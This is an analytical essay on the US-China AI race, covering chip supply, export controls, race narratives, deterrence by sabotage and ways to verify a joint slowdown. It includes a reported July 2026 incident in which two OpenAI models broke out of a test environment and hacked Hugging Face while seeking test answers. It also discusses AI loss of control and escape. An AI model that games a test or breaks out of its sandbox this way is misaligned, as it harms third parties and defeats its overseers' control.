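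China is less short of buildings and electricity than of chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, against 56 in the United States. These figures include ordinary data centres as well as those for AI. China is also likely to add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years, so if it ever got enough good chips, it could power them.

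Chinese companies can also rent computers abroad. Citing the *South China Morning Post*, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) puts this capacity at about a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, unless new American rules prevent the increase. The 2026 capacity is far more than Horinger's, but slightly less than that of Colossus 2 alone.

The difference in spending is about as large as the difference in compute. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. In early 2025 Alibaba promised about $52 billion over three years, at the time the largest investment in AI infrastructure by a private Chinese company. Alibaba's pledge and the Bank of China's programme together come to roughly $45 billion a year, or 7% of what the four American companies plan to spend. This leaves out other large Chinese spenders such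 as ByteDance and Tencent, so the real gap is smaller, but still large.

### "The most dangerous fiction"

Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the stronger form of the race narrative, in which China is trying to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world. In a 2025 article for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, set out the evidence against it. Most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect general AI soon, and they saw today's methods as a promising step but probably not enough. China's top leaders had not made general AI a national target, and it was unclear whether they even wanted it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke concluded that the race to general AI is between American companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument, that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win.

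Many of the Americans who promote the story of a race with China gain from it. This is a reason to check their claims, but a company that wants a subsidy may still be right about China. Ó hÉigeartaigh's stronger argument is the lack of evidence from China for a race. Researchers have looked in Chinese plans, budgets and party journals for a national effort to build superintelligence first and have not found one.

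His finding is only partly reassuring, because China may still want to lead in AI. VandeHei thinks both governments believe that the country with the most powerful AI will be the leading economic and military power in the coming decades. China may expect to win by using AI more widely, with cheap models and more robots. More than half of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 went to China.

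There is also some evidence that talk of a race can be self-fulfilling. The White House published its action plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, while AI specialists were gathering in Shanghai for the 2025 World AI Conference. According to Transformer, one Chinese participant complained that the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

### Hidden aims, fast followers and cheap caution

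Sceptics of the view reply that China could be racing in secret, and would have good reasons to, since an open race would bring tighter export controls. But a secret project on the American scale would be hard to hide. By Cottier and Bye's figures, Huawei had sold about 907,000 units of its main AI chip by the end of March 2026. Together these would have the computing power of about 690,000 H100s, or some 60% of Colossus 2. The project would have to take most of the country's own best chips away from companies that would notice, or rely on foreign chips that Washington is trying to track. It would also need a lot of cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. Beijing could still hide its intentions, or a smaller project that relied on better algorithms.

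A more serious objection is that China may not need to race because it can follow. AI knowledge leaks and rivals copy it rapidly, according to a Lawfare article that argues against the idea of an AI race. *The Great AI Game*, a paper from oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, reports that open models have repeatedly come close to the frontier within months. If America spends hundreds of billions of dollars on discovering what works and China can copy it half a year later, waiting is a sensible strategy. But waiting for this reason is not restraint, because a country that follows closely will reach general AI soon after the leader does.

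Following the leaders also has limits. Distillation can bring a company's model close to the one it copies but not far past it, and it requires access to that model. In a fast intelligence explosion, even half a year's lead could be decisive. A patient Chinese government might then decide within weeks to race, and it would have AI companies and engineers ready. Its shortage of chips would be harder to fix. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

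The third reply, that a country gives up little by being cautious when it is behind, is a fair objection to Ding's speech and to Chinese calls for safe AI in general. But some of Beijing's choices did put Chinese AI developers at a disadvantage. In 2023 Baidu had to wait months to release its chatbot to the public while the regulator finished its rules, although Chinese companies were already trying to catch up with ChatGPT. And after Washington relaxed its controls on the H200, Beijing limited imports of the chip to protect its own chipmakers.

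China's limits on chip imports are the best evidence that it is not in a hurry. A government that expected general AI to decide the balance of power within a few years would want every good chip it could buy. Beijing instead accepted less computing power now so that it could rely on Chinese chips later. That choice makes sense for a country preparing for a long competition, so the limits don't show that Beijing wants to hold general AI back, or that it would stay patient once its own chips were good enough.

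The evidence supports the claim that the Chinese state was not racing to general AI in 2025 and probably still isn't in late 2026. Much less evidence supports the claim that it will hold the technology back. Licensing delayed products, and *Qiushi* printed a warning, but neither stopped a company from training a more capable model.

### Signs that China had begun to race

ChinaTalk suggested watching for a government or large investors who began "radically centralizing resources" while changing their tone in public. Several more specific signs would be visible from outside:

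- The government moves chips from scattered data centres into one or two huge sites. Horinger had only about a tenth of all the main Huawei AI chips sold so far, so a large rise in any one site's share would stand out.
- Beijing lifts its limits on imported chips and encourages companies to buy as many as Washington will allow.
- A national plan sets a date for general AI, or officials start to win promotion for reaching it rather than for spreading AI through their local industries.
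- Leading laboratories stop publishing their best models and methods on government orders. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. Reuters has reported that China told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, which is a small step in that direction, although a government may do this simply to protect trade secrets.
- Regulators exempt the most capable models from the licensing that slowed Baidu.

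More power stations, robots or AI in hospitals would be weak evidence of a race, because China's AI Plus policy already calls for wide use of AI. A company that stopped releasing its models might only want to charge for them. Several of the signs appearing within a few months would be much harder to explain without a race.

To hold general AI back deliberately, Beijing would have to limit what companies may train, as well as what they may sell, and accept some loss as a result. Zhipu's plan for a model that trains itself would be a good test, because Beijing could forbid the project, leave it alone or fund it.

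## The case for staying ahead of China, and its critics

Evidence that China is not racing does not persuade most Americans who want to stay ahead of it, because they expect Beijing to join the race once it sees what general AI can do. They want the United States to be too far ahead to catch by then. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that the Communist Party would wake up to general AI and that "the free world's very survival is at stake", according to Transformer's history of the race narrative.

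### Why a lead might matter

Supporters of staying ahead believe that the first country to build superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. A country with "subnuclear dominance" might have a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a rival's power grid, but the rival could still answer with nuclear missiles. A country with a "strategic monopoly" could neutralise those missiles too, and might be as overwhelming to its rival as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs.

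Even a short lead could be enough if AI took over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher working at 100 times human speed, and suppose that this makes progress only ten times faster. A nine-month lead would then be worth seven and a half years of ordinary progress.

Supporters also think it matters who wins. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has called Chinese "global dominance" the greatest single risk of AI, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable. In 2024, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described how democracies might use a lead. A coalition of them would develop AI quickly, keep key chips from its rivals and achieve "robust military superiority". It would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies. Countries that refused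 would face the coalition's much stronger military.

The last argument for staying ahead is that a lead allows time for safety testing. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and spends six of them testing a dangerous model before building the next one. It would still build that next model three months before China. If the two countries were level, the same six months would put China in front. This is what Aschenbrenner meant by cashing in part of a lead, and it helps explain why some people who fear losing control of AI also want strict export controls.

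The plan requires a president to pause development for testing just when general AI seems closest, without being sure how far behind China is. Each pause also uses up some of the lead. A government with a nine-month lead that spent six months testing one model would have three months left for all the later and more dangerous ones, unless it pulled ahead again.

### What American officials mean by winning

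The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation in 2024 was a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop general AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe the dominant view among American politicians at the time as a less specific wish to keep a general technological advantage over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence.

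The Biden administration had come closer to the commission's view. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT appeared, several key members of the administration came to believe that general AI might arrive soon and suddenly, and give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. They relied on export controls to keep China from developing it.

Trump's officials talk about the race even more, but many of them define winning differently. When Trump launched the AI Action Plan in July 2025, he declared that America "is going to win it". *Please don't win the AI race* quotes this line to argue against it. The plan aims for dominance mainly through wide use of American technology. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent general AI a harmful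 distraction. In 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard.

Sacks describes a competition for customers, in which a country can fall behind one year and recover the next. That competition gives a government reasons to build data centres and promote exports, but no reason to accept a serious risk of catastrophe. Politicians who speak of "the race" without saying whether they mean Sacks's or Aschenbrenner's can use the urgency of Aschenbrenner's argument to promote policies that Sacks's argument is enough to justify. Trump could have meant either race when he said in September 2026, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so."

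### The argument against regulation at home

If every month counts, any rule that delays American companies by a month seems to help China. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without the ban, but it did not become law.

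Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, accepts for the sake of argument that national security should come first and asks whether deregulation helps. To help, deregulation would have to produce a lasting lead, speed up innovation and leave the country safer overall, and Abiri thinks it does none of these.

A lasting lead is unlikely because AI spreads quickly. The gap between the best American and Chinese models on standard tests shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Later estimates put China six to nine months behind. Both findings can be true, because a small difference in scores can take months to close, and the gap may have grown again. Even so, a lead of that length is not worth giving up safety rules permanently.

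The evidence on innovation is weaker. Abiri points out that environmental standards did not kill the car industry and credits them with producing Tesla and BYD. But much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to AI. Baidu's wait for permission to release its chatbot in 2023 suggests that licensing can delay a company by months. Even so, Chinese developers closed most of the gap with American developers in test scores while Beijing was licensing chatbots and Washington was not. When Sacks defended Trump's repeal of Biden's order on AI, he complained that the order had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same, although China already had binding rules.

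Abiri argues that deregulation would make it easier for foreign governments to spread disinformation, and later for small groups to make biological weapons. An unregulated race to general AI would also leave governments with fewer ways to keep the AI under control. Supporters of racing can reply that a Chinese victory would be worse than all of this, but that justifies dropping the rules only if doing so makes an American victory much more likely.

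### Who promotes the race narrative

Companies that would benefit from government money or looser rules have done much to spread the story of a race with China. Transformer's history of this story draws largely on *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, and begins in 2017. That year, according to *The New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched a Manhattan Project for general AI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

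In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Six years later a website paid for by Andreessen's investment firm claimed that a California bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI". The bill would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan and used the rivalry to support every proposal.

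Some of the same companies sell to the government. Palantir and Scale AI both urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, and both won contracts, worth up to $10 billion for Palantir and $249 million for Scale. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* says the story of an arms race brings American AI firms government patronage. The industry also spends heavily on elections. A campaign group started by Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour AI and oppose policies that the group says would help China win.

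Money doesn't fully explain the support for staying ahead of China. Transformer accepts that some supporters sincerely fear China. Anthropic has asked for tighter export controls and Nvidia for looser ones, and each has said its policy would help America win. Researchers with no chips to sell also shaped the Biden administration's export controls. Some of them worked at organisations funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes that is also Transformer's main funder.

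Alexandr Wang's record shows how flexible the case for staying ahead of China can be. In January 2025, as head of Scale AI, he took out a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Two months later he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns that an American attempt to monopolise superintelligence would probably provoke an attack.

### Selling chips to the rival

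Chip exports are a good test of whether Washington believes in a race to general AI, because chips are what China lacks most. Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund defended export controls in a debate reported by IT Brief UK, citing the head of DeepSeek, who had said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money. Paul Triolo argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the controls could lead to conflict and prevent a global agreement on AI safety.

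The Trump administration has followed both policies in turn. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed to comply with American limits. Three months later it allowed them again, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The *Winning the Race* plan came out the same month. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how the decision to allow the sales angered national security experts.

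The agreement to sell the much stronger H200 followed in December. Nvidia would send the chips through the United States, where the government would collect a 25% tariff. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had helped arrange the agreement and said giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the export controls, pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

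Few of the chips reached China. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that exports had been "minimal". China had its own reasons to limit them. In August it let in the first deliveries, for ByteDance and Tencent, and decided on each case separately. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. The H200 has about the same computing power as the H100, so 100,000 of them would have more computing power than Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's entire site at Horinger.

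On 16 November Washington issued new export rules. The next day Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling the H200 in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang had stepped down the week before. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia had American approval for the sales. So by late November 2026, Nvidia's decision, more than a government ban, kept the H200 out of China.

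Selling the H200 to China was reckless if general AI will soon give the first country to build it power over all others, but it made sense if winning means that the world uses American technology. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. The sales weaken the claim that rivalry leaves governments no choice, because the US government chose to help its rival for the sake of tariffs and market share.

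### After the victory

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks supporters of racing what they would do after they won. In his scenario, the United States gets general AI a year or two before China. Xi Jinping sees that it works, declares a national emergency and orders China to catch up, using whatever it can copy or steal. That leaves America perhaps a year as the only country with millions of AI workers.

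Gwern considers what America could do with a lead over China. It could hack Chinese AI projects on a huge scale or get United Nations approval to bomb them. It could share the technology to placate China. Or it could enjoy a year of economic growth above 10% until the Chinese AIs arrived, which would hardly justify the danger. Gwern suspects that a government would choose whatever was easiest at the time, and does not accept "ask the AI" as a plan.

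The atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent for staying ahead. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years, until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviets before they could do so. Gwern says this plan could have kept the monopoly but "was never going to happen".

Amodei's coalition plan is one answer to Gwern, since it sets out what the winner would offer and threaten. Another is that the first general AI would improve itself so quickly that a year's lead would grow. Both answers assume that the lead would survive spying. If Chinese agents stole the finished model, China would avoid most of the time and expense of building it. Both also assume that the winner could make a nuclear-armed country change its government or stop it from building a rival AI.

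### Nuclear weapons

In his chapter of the Perry World House collection, Fearon argues that general AI would not give the winner much of this power. North Korea's economy is tiny and its population is 7% of America's, yet its nuclear weapons protect it well against invasion. America's thousands of extra warheads have not made North Korea's leaders give way. Before 1945, the stronger side could expect to win a war between great powers. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid the stronger one, and a government cares more about its own survival than anyone else cares about overthrowing it.

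To escape nuclear retaliation, a country with advanced AI would have to destroy all the other side's nuclear weapons at once or stop almost all of them from reaching their targets. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores at the same moment. Thousands of steps would all have to work, and no one could rehearse them in real conditions. If a rival has 100 hidden launchers and AI gives the attacker a 99% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all of them is only about 37%, assuming each attempt succeeds or fails independently.

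Cyberattacks could disable the weapons' communications, but probably not for long, and the state under attack could cut more of its systems off from outside networks. A perfect missile shield might be even harder to build, because missiles can change course at random and the state launching them can add decoys. Fearon also notes that smugglers bring in large amounts of drugs despite great efforts to stop them, and sees no reason a desperate state could not smuggle in small nuclear bombs.

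Fearon expects AI to matter in smaller wars. For instance, China might use it to hit American bases early in a war over Taiwan, although he guesses that AI will help defenders more than attackers overall. He allows one exception to his argument, an AI that could control people's minds, but thinks such a power would create worse problems than the loss of a deterrent. He adds that even if superintelligence could do anything physics allows, racing to get it would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

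Rendall and colleagues, however, quote the suggestion that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. Fearon cannot rule this out. But the obstacles he describes are specific, and nobody has explained how an AI would overcome all of them. A nuclear state could also add more decoys and hidden weapons as soon as it became worried. The claim of a decisive advantage has less evidence behind it than any other part of the case for racing.

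### "The Manhattan Trap"

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman assume that Fearon is wrong, but argue that racing is still a bad idea. They grant supporters of a race that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments put their survival first and understand what superintelligence would mean. They derive three dangers from these assumptions.

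The first danger is war. If superintelligence will make China's nuclear weapons useless, then an American project to build it threatens China's survival. A Chinese government that understood this would have reason to attack before the project was finished, because afterwards it would be unable to defend itself. It might use a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways America might avoid such an attack. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and America would have no reason to hurry. America might hide the project, but so many chips and engineers and so much electricity would be hard to conceal. Or China might hold back because it thought it could win. The race would then have to be very close, and America would have no spare months for safety.

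Secrecy creates another problem. If Chinese spies can get into the project, the lead disappears. If they can't, China has more reason to attack. Strict security would also push the work into a few sites, which are easier to bomb. This undermines the plan to use a lead for safety work, because any lead long enough for that would also frighten China.

The second danger is loss of control. An AI that could defeat China's armed forces could also defeat America's if it escaped. To gain such an advantage before anyone caught up, the AI would have to improve extremely fast, so methods that had controlled one version might fail on a much stronger one a few weeks later. A race would increase this danger by moving researchers from safety work to speeding up development.

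Even if the AI stayed under American control, only a few Americans would control it. The company, official or general in charge would gain the same advantage over Congress, the courts and everyone else in the country that America gained over China. That would make a coup much easier. This third danger matters most to people who want to race to save democracy, since they would be relying on the good will of whoever ran a secret project.

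Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two governments are in a trust dilemma, where each would rather hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with made-up scores:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 10 for each | America 0, China 2 |
| **America races** | America 2, China 0 | 1 for each |

America does better by matching China's choice. If China holds back, America scores 10 by holding back too and 2 by racing. If China races, America scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Let *p* be the chance that China holds back. America's expected score is then 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so with these scores America would need only slight confidence that China will hold back.

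The result depends on the score given to racing while China holds back. If that score rises from 2 to 12, racing becomes the better choice whatever China does, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman give it a 2 because they expect the winner to face war, loss of control or a coup. An official who thinks that American engineers can control the AI and that China would not dare to attack will give it a much higher score. No experiment can show in advance which view is right.

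A country may also race despite the dangers. In another of their examples, America believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't, and considers that outcome as bad as the catastrophe. America therefore goes ahead, and would stop only if something such as inspections brought the chance of China building it below 10%.

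The argument is strongest against the commission's Manhattan Project. It is weak against the view that America should have better chips and use AI more widely than China, because that view doesn't depend on either of the two beliefs. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge this.

### Deterrence by sabotage

China might be able to sabotage an AI lab in California, even though it cannot order the lab to close. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could restrain both China and the United States without a treaty, because any country that tried to dominate AI would expect its rivals to wreck the project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return.

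The attacks would become more severe if milder ones failed. Spies would first find out what the project was doing. Hackers or bribed employees could then quietly spoil its training data or make its chips fail more often, and the victim might not notice, because training runs often go wrong anyway. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants would come next, followed by missile strikes on the data centres. Burying a data centre would add several years and push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

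Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the United States and China are already in this situation and need to manage it. They say each country should tell the other what it would attack and how, and should build large data centres far from cities. They also suggest inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones. AI could carry these out so that no human sees secret code. The result might be a stalemate that delays superintelligence.

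The threat may not be credible. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Attacking China's data centres today would be far more dangerous, because China can now retaliate with nuclear weapons. But leaders might take the risk if they saw an intelligence explosion under way. According to AI Frontiers, President Kennedy confronted the Soviet Union in the Cuban missile crisis although he put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even.

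Beijing would also have to believe that it had a great deal to lose. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists as the theory's first premise that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, ending the party's rule or the country's status as a great power. Chinese planners who compare AI to electricity have little reason to expect this. If they don't expect it, they won't threaten to sabotage American projects, and there will be no such threat to restrain Washington.

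Sabotage might not work either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect it to slow AI down only temporarily. They also warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking, missiles would be the only way left to sabotage them, which would make each crisis much more dangerous. A country with better AI might reach that level of protection first, so the threat of sabotage could fail against the leading country, the one that most needs deterring.

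A government would also struggle to know when to attack. Progress in AI is gradual, and no visible event marks the start of a bid for dominance. Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the Perry World House collection, doubts that outsiders can tell from visible signs alone what a data centre is doing. Some of the chips may be in a third country, since Chinese companies rent computers abroad. A government could easily attack the wrong site, or attack because it wrongly believed that its rival was about to win.

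Deterrence by sabotage therefore depends heavily on the inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. They reject a voluntary halt because neither side could check that the other had stopped. But if inspectors could tell a dangerous project from a harmless one well enough for a rival government to decide whether to bomb it, they could also check whether a country was keeping an agreement to stop.

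## The case for slowing down together, and how it could be checked

Supporters of a joint slowdown would use such inspections to enforce an agreement, which they think would leave both countries better off.

### Why both countries would gain

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race: defeat, war and loss of control. They think a race would make war more likely, partly because governments might let machines make nuclear decisions to save time. Each country hurries because it fears defeat, which hurts only the loser, but loss of control would hurt both countries, whichever built the AI.

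This last danger became less hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were looking for the answers to the test they were taking, and nobody had told them to attack the company. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face contained the attack days before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. The damage was small, and the incident doesn't show that an AI could take power from a government.

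Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use made-up scores to show how such dangers change the choice. Each country scores 3 if both hold back. A country that races alone scores 4 and leaves the other with 0. Supporters of racing would give each country 2 if both race, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower this to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe. Even then, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. The danger makes an agreement more valuable to both, but it doesn't remove the temptation to cheat. (Katzke and Futerman got a more hopeful result by assuming that winning alone would be worth little.)

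Inspections could remove the temptation to cheat. Suppose a country that cheats has a chance *q* of getting caught early enough for the other to start racing too. It scores 1 if caught and 4 if not, or 4 − 3*q* on average. Keeping the agreement scores 3, which is better whenever *q* is above one third. If both countries racing scored 2, as supporters of racing prefer, *q* would have to be above one half. So the more dangerous both governments think a race is, the less reliable inspections need to be. But a leader who gave winning alone a score of 10 would cheat unless the chance of getting caught was above 78%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their scores matters, so these thresholds are just illustrations.

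A slowdown helps only if people use the extra time well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails them. Some work, such as passing laws or reaching a settlement with a rival, takes time however capable the models are.

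Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need powerful models to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei makes a similar point about the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. He says that studying the weak models of that time would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. But he thinks today's models are strong enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

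Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that it would take much longer, many years, to make the risk very small. How long a slowdown must last largely determines whether the United States needs China's help. The United States could come close to managing a one-year slowdown alone by using up its lead, as Aschenbrenner proposed, but no lead is long enough for a ten-year slowdown, which would require an agreement.

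### The proposals of 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July, makes the mildest proposal. It asks the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, in case one is ever needed. It would not itself slow anything down, as it sets no limit and names no event that should trigger a slowdown. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Nolan quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying that "they don't want a pause".

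The statement left "pacing" undefined. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take it to mean controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, reach a given level of AI capability. That could involve anything from a short delay to a halt lasting years.

Amodei went further in his essay of 12 September, which calls for slower progress now. He had two reasons. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and he feared that in six to twelve months a group of AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over computers across the internet. His plan has three steps, which different people would have to take:

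- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its own employees, so that they can check its safety work. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress. They would need government help, partly because some agreements between competitors may be illegal.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

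For the United States and China, the last step would mean a "speed limit" on AI development. Forlini (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that Amodei wanted the two countries at least to promise not to use AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted the United States to keep refusing to sell China advanced chips. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have stayed close to the frontier by exploiting loopholes in the export controls.

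At the end of November, Amodei made the speed limit more specific. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes an American law that would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve its future models. Each new model of this kind would restart the waiting period. Amodei still rejects a full pause because he thinks it is unworkable and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

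The waiting period would delay AI progress less than it seems to. In Lifland's forecasting model, a rule that starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements delays the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, which would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept it up. These figures suggest that a waiting period is good practice for a slowdown but gives researchers far less time than Amodei's extra year or two.

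A cap on electricity would be simpler. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Only those two countries would need to sign, and the cap would apply as soon as they did. Continuations accepts that the cap is a coarse measure, but expects it to cause a long delay because self-improving AI would need huge amounts of new computing power.

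The most ambitious proposals would cover more countries or stop more work. William MacAskill has called for a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion. It is meant for the moment when AI begins to drive its own progress, which may be hard to recognise from outside. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July, describes an international agreement to control when developers reach new levels of capability.

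Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, before any such agreement exists, to gain time and show Beijing that it is serious. It would then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race whatever America offered, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland and colleagues add that a slowdown in America alone would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer new methods to steal, though this is true only while China is behind.

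Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks governments will probably try to control the pace of AI. But Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what this would involve. This lets supporters promise benefits that no actual rule would bring, and opponents attack rules that nobody has proposed. A treaty would have to be much more precise, because inspectors can count the chips in a building but can't check a "balanced rate" of progress.

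### What inspectors can count

An agreement would probably begin with each government declaring its large AI data centres, including who owns them, which chips they hold and how much electricity they use. Each would then check the other's declaration for mistakes and omissions. It could do some of this without permission, for example by satellite, but would need consent to send inspectors or install equipment. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) discusses both kinds of method and how a government frightened by an AI accident might combine them.

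Chips are the most useful thing to count, and inspectors could record their serial numbers at the factory and follow each shipment. They could later visit data centres to check that a random sample was still there. Chips that companies have already bought are harder to trace, because smugglers' records are unreliable and Huawei would have to show foreigners where its chips went, including any it sold to the army.

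Inspectors could make a second count from electricity use. They could estimate that use from satellite photographs of the cooling equipment, as Epoch AI did at Horinger, but the top of its range for that site was about four times the bottom. That is good enough to tell a giant data centre from a medium-sized one, but not to prove that a country has exceeded its limit by a tenth. Inspectors could be much more accurate if they read the meters and counted the racks.

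### Checking what the chips are doing

Counting chips is enough to enforce a cap on computing power. A ban on training stronger models is harder to enforce, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers.

Training a model and answering questions look different from outside the chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one model and must constantly exchange their results. Chips that answer questions can work in small groups that exchange little data with each other. Inspectors could therefore install devices on the cables between groups of chips to measure the traffic, or limit the speed of those cables so that a large training run would be too slow to be worthwhile. But the difference is shrinking, because companies now do much of their training by having a model attempt millions of problems and rewarding its successes, and most of that work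 looks like answering questions.

Inspectors could also check a company's own records. The company would save a copy of its model at regular intervals during training, together with the data it used. Inspectors would pick a few intervals at random and repeat the calculations on a computer that both sides trusted. If their result differed from the next saved copy by more than rounding errors, the company must have done something else with its chips. This would catch false records, but it would not reveal an undeclared data centre.

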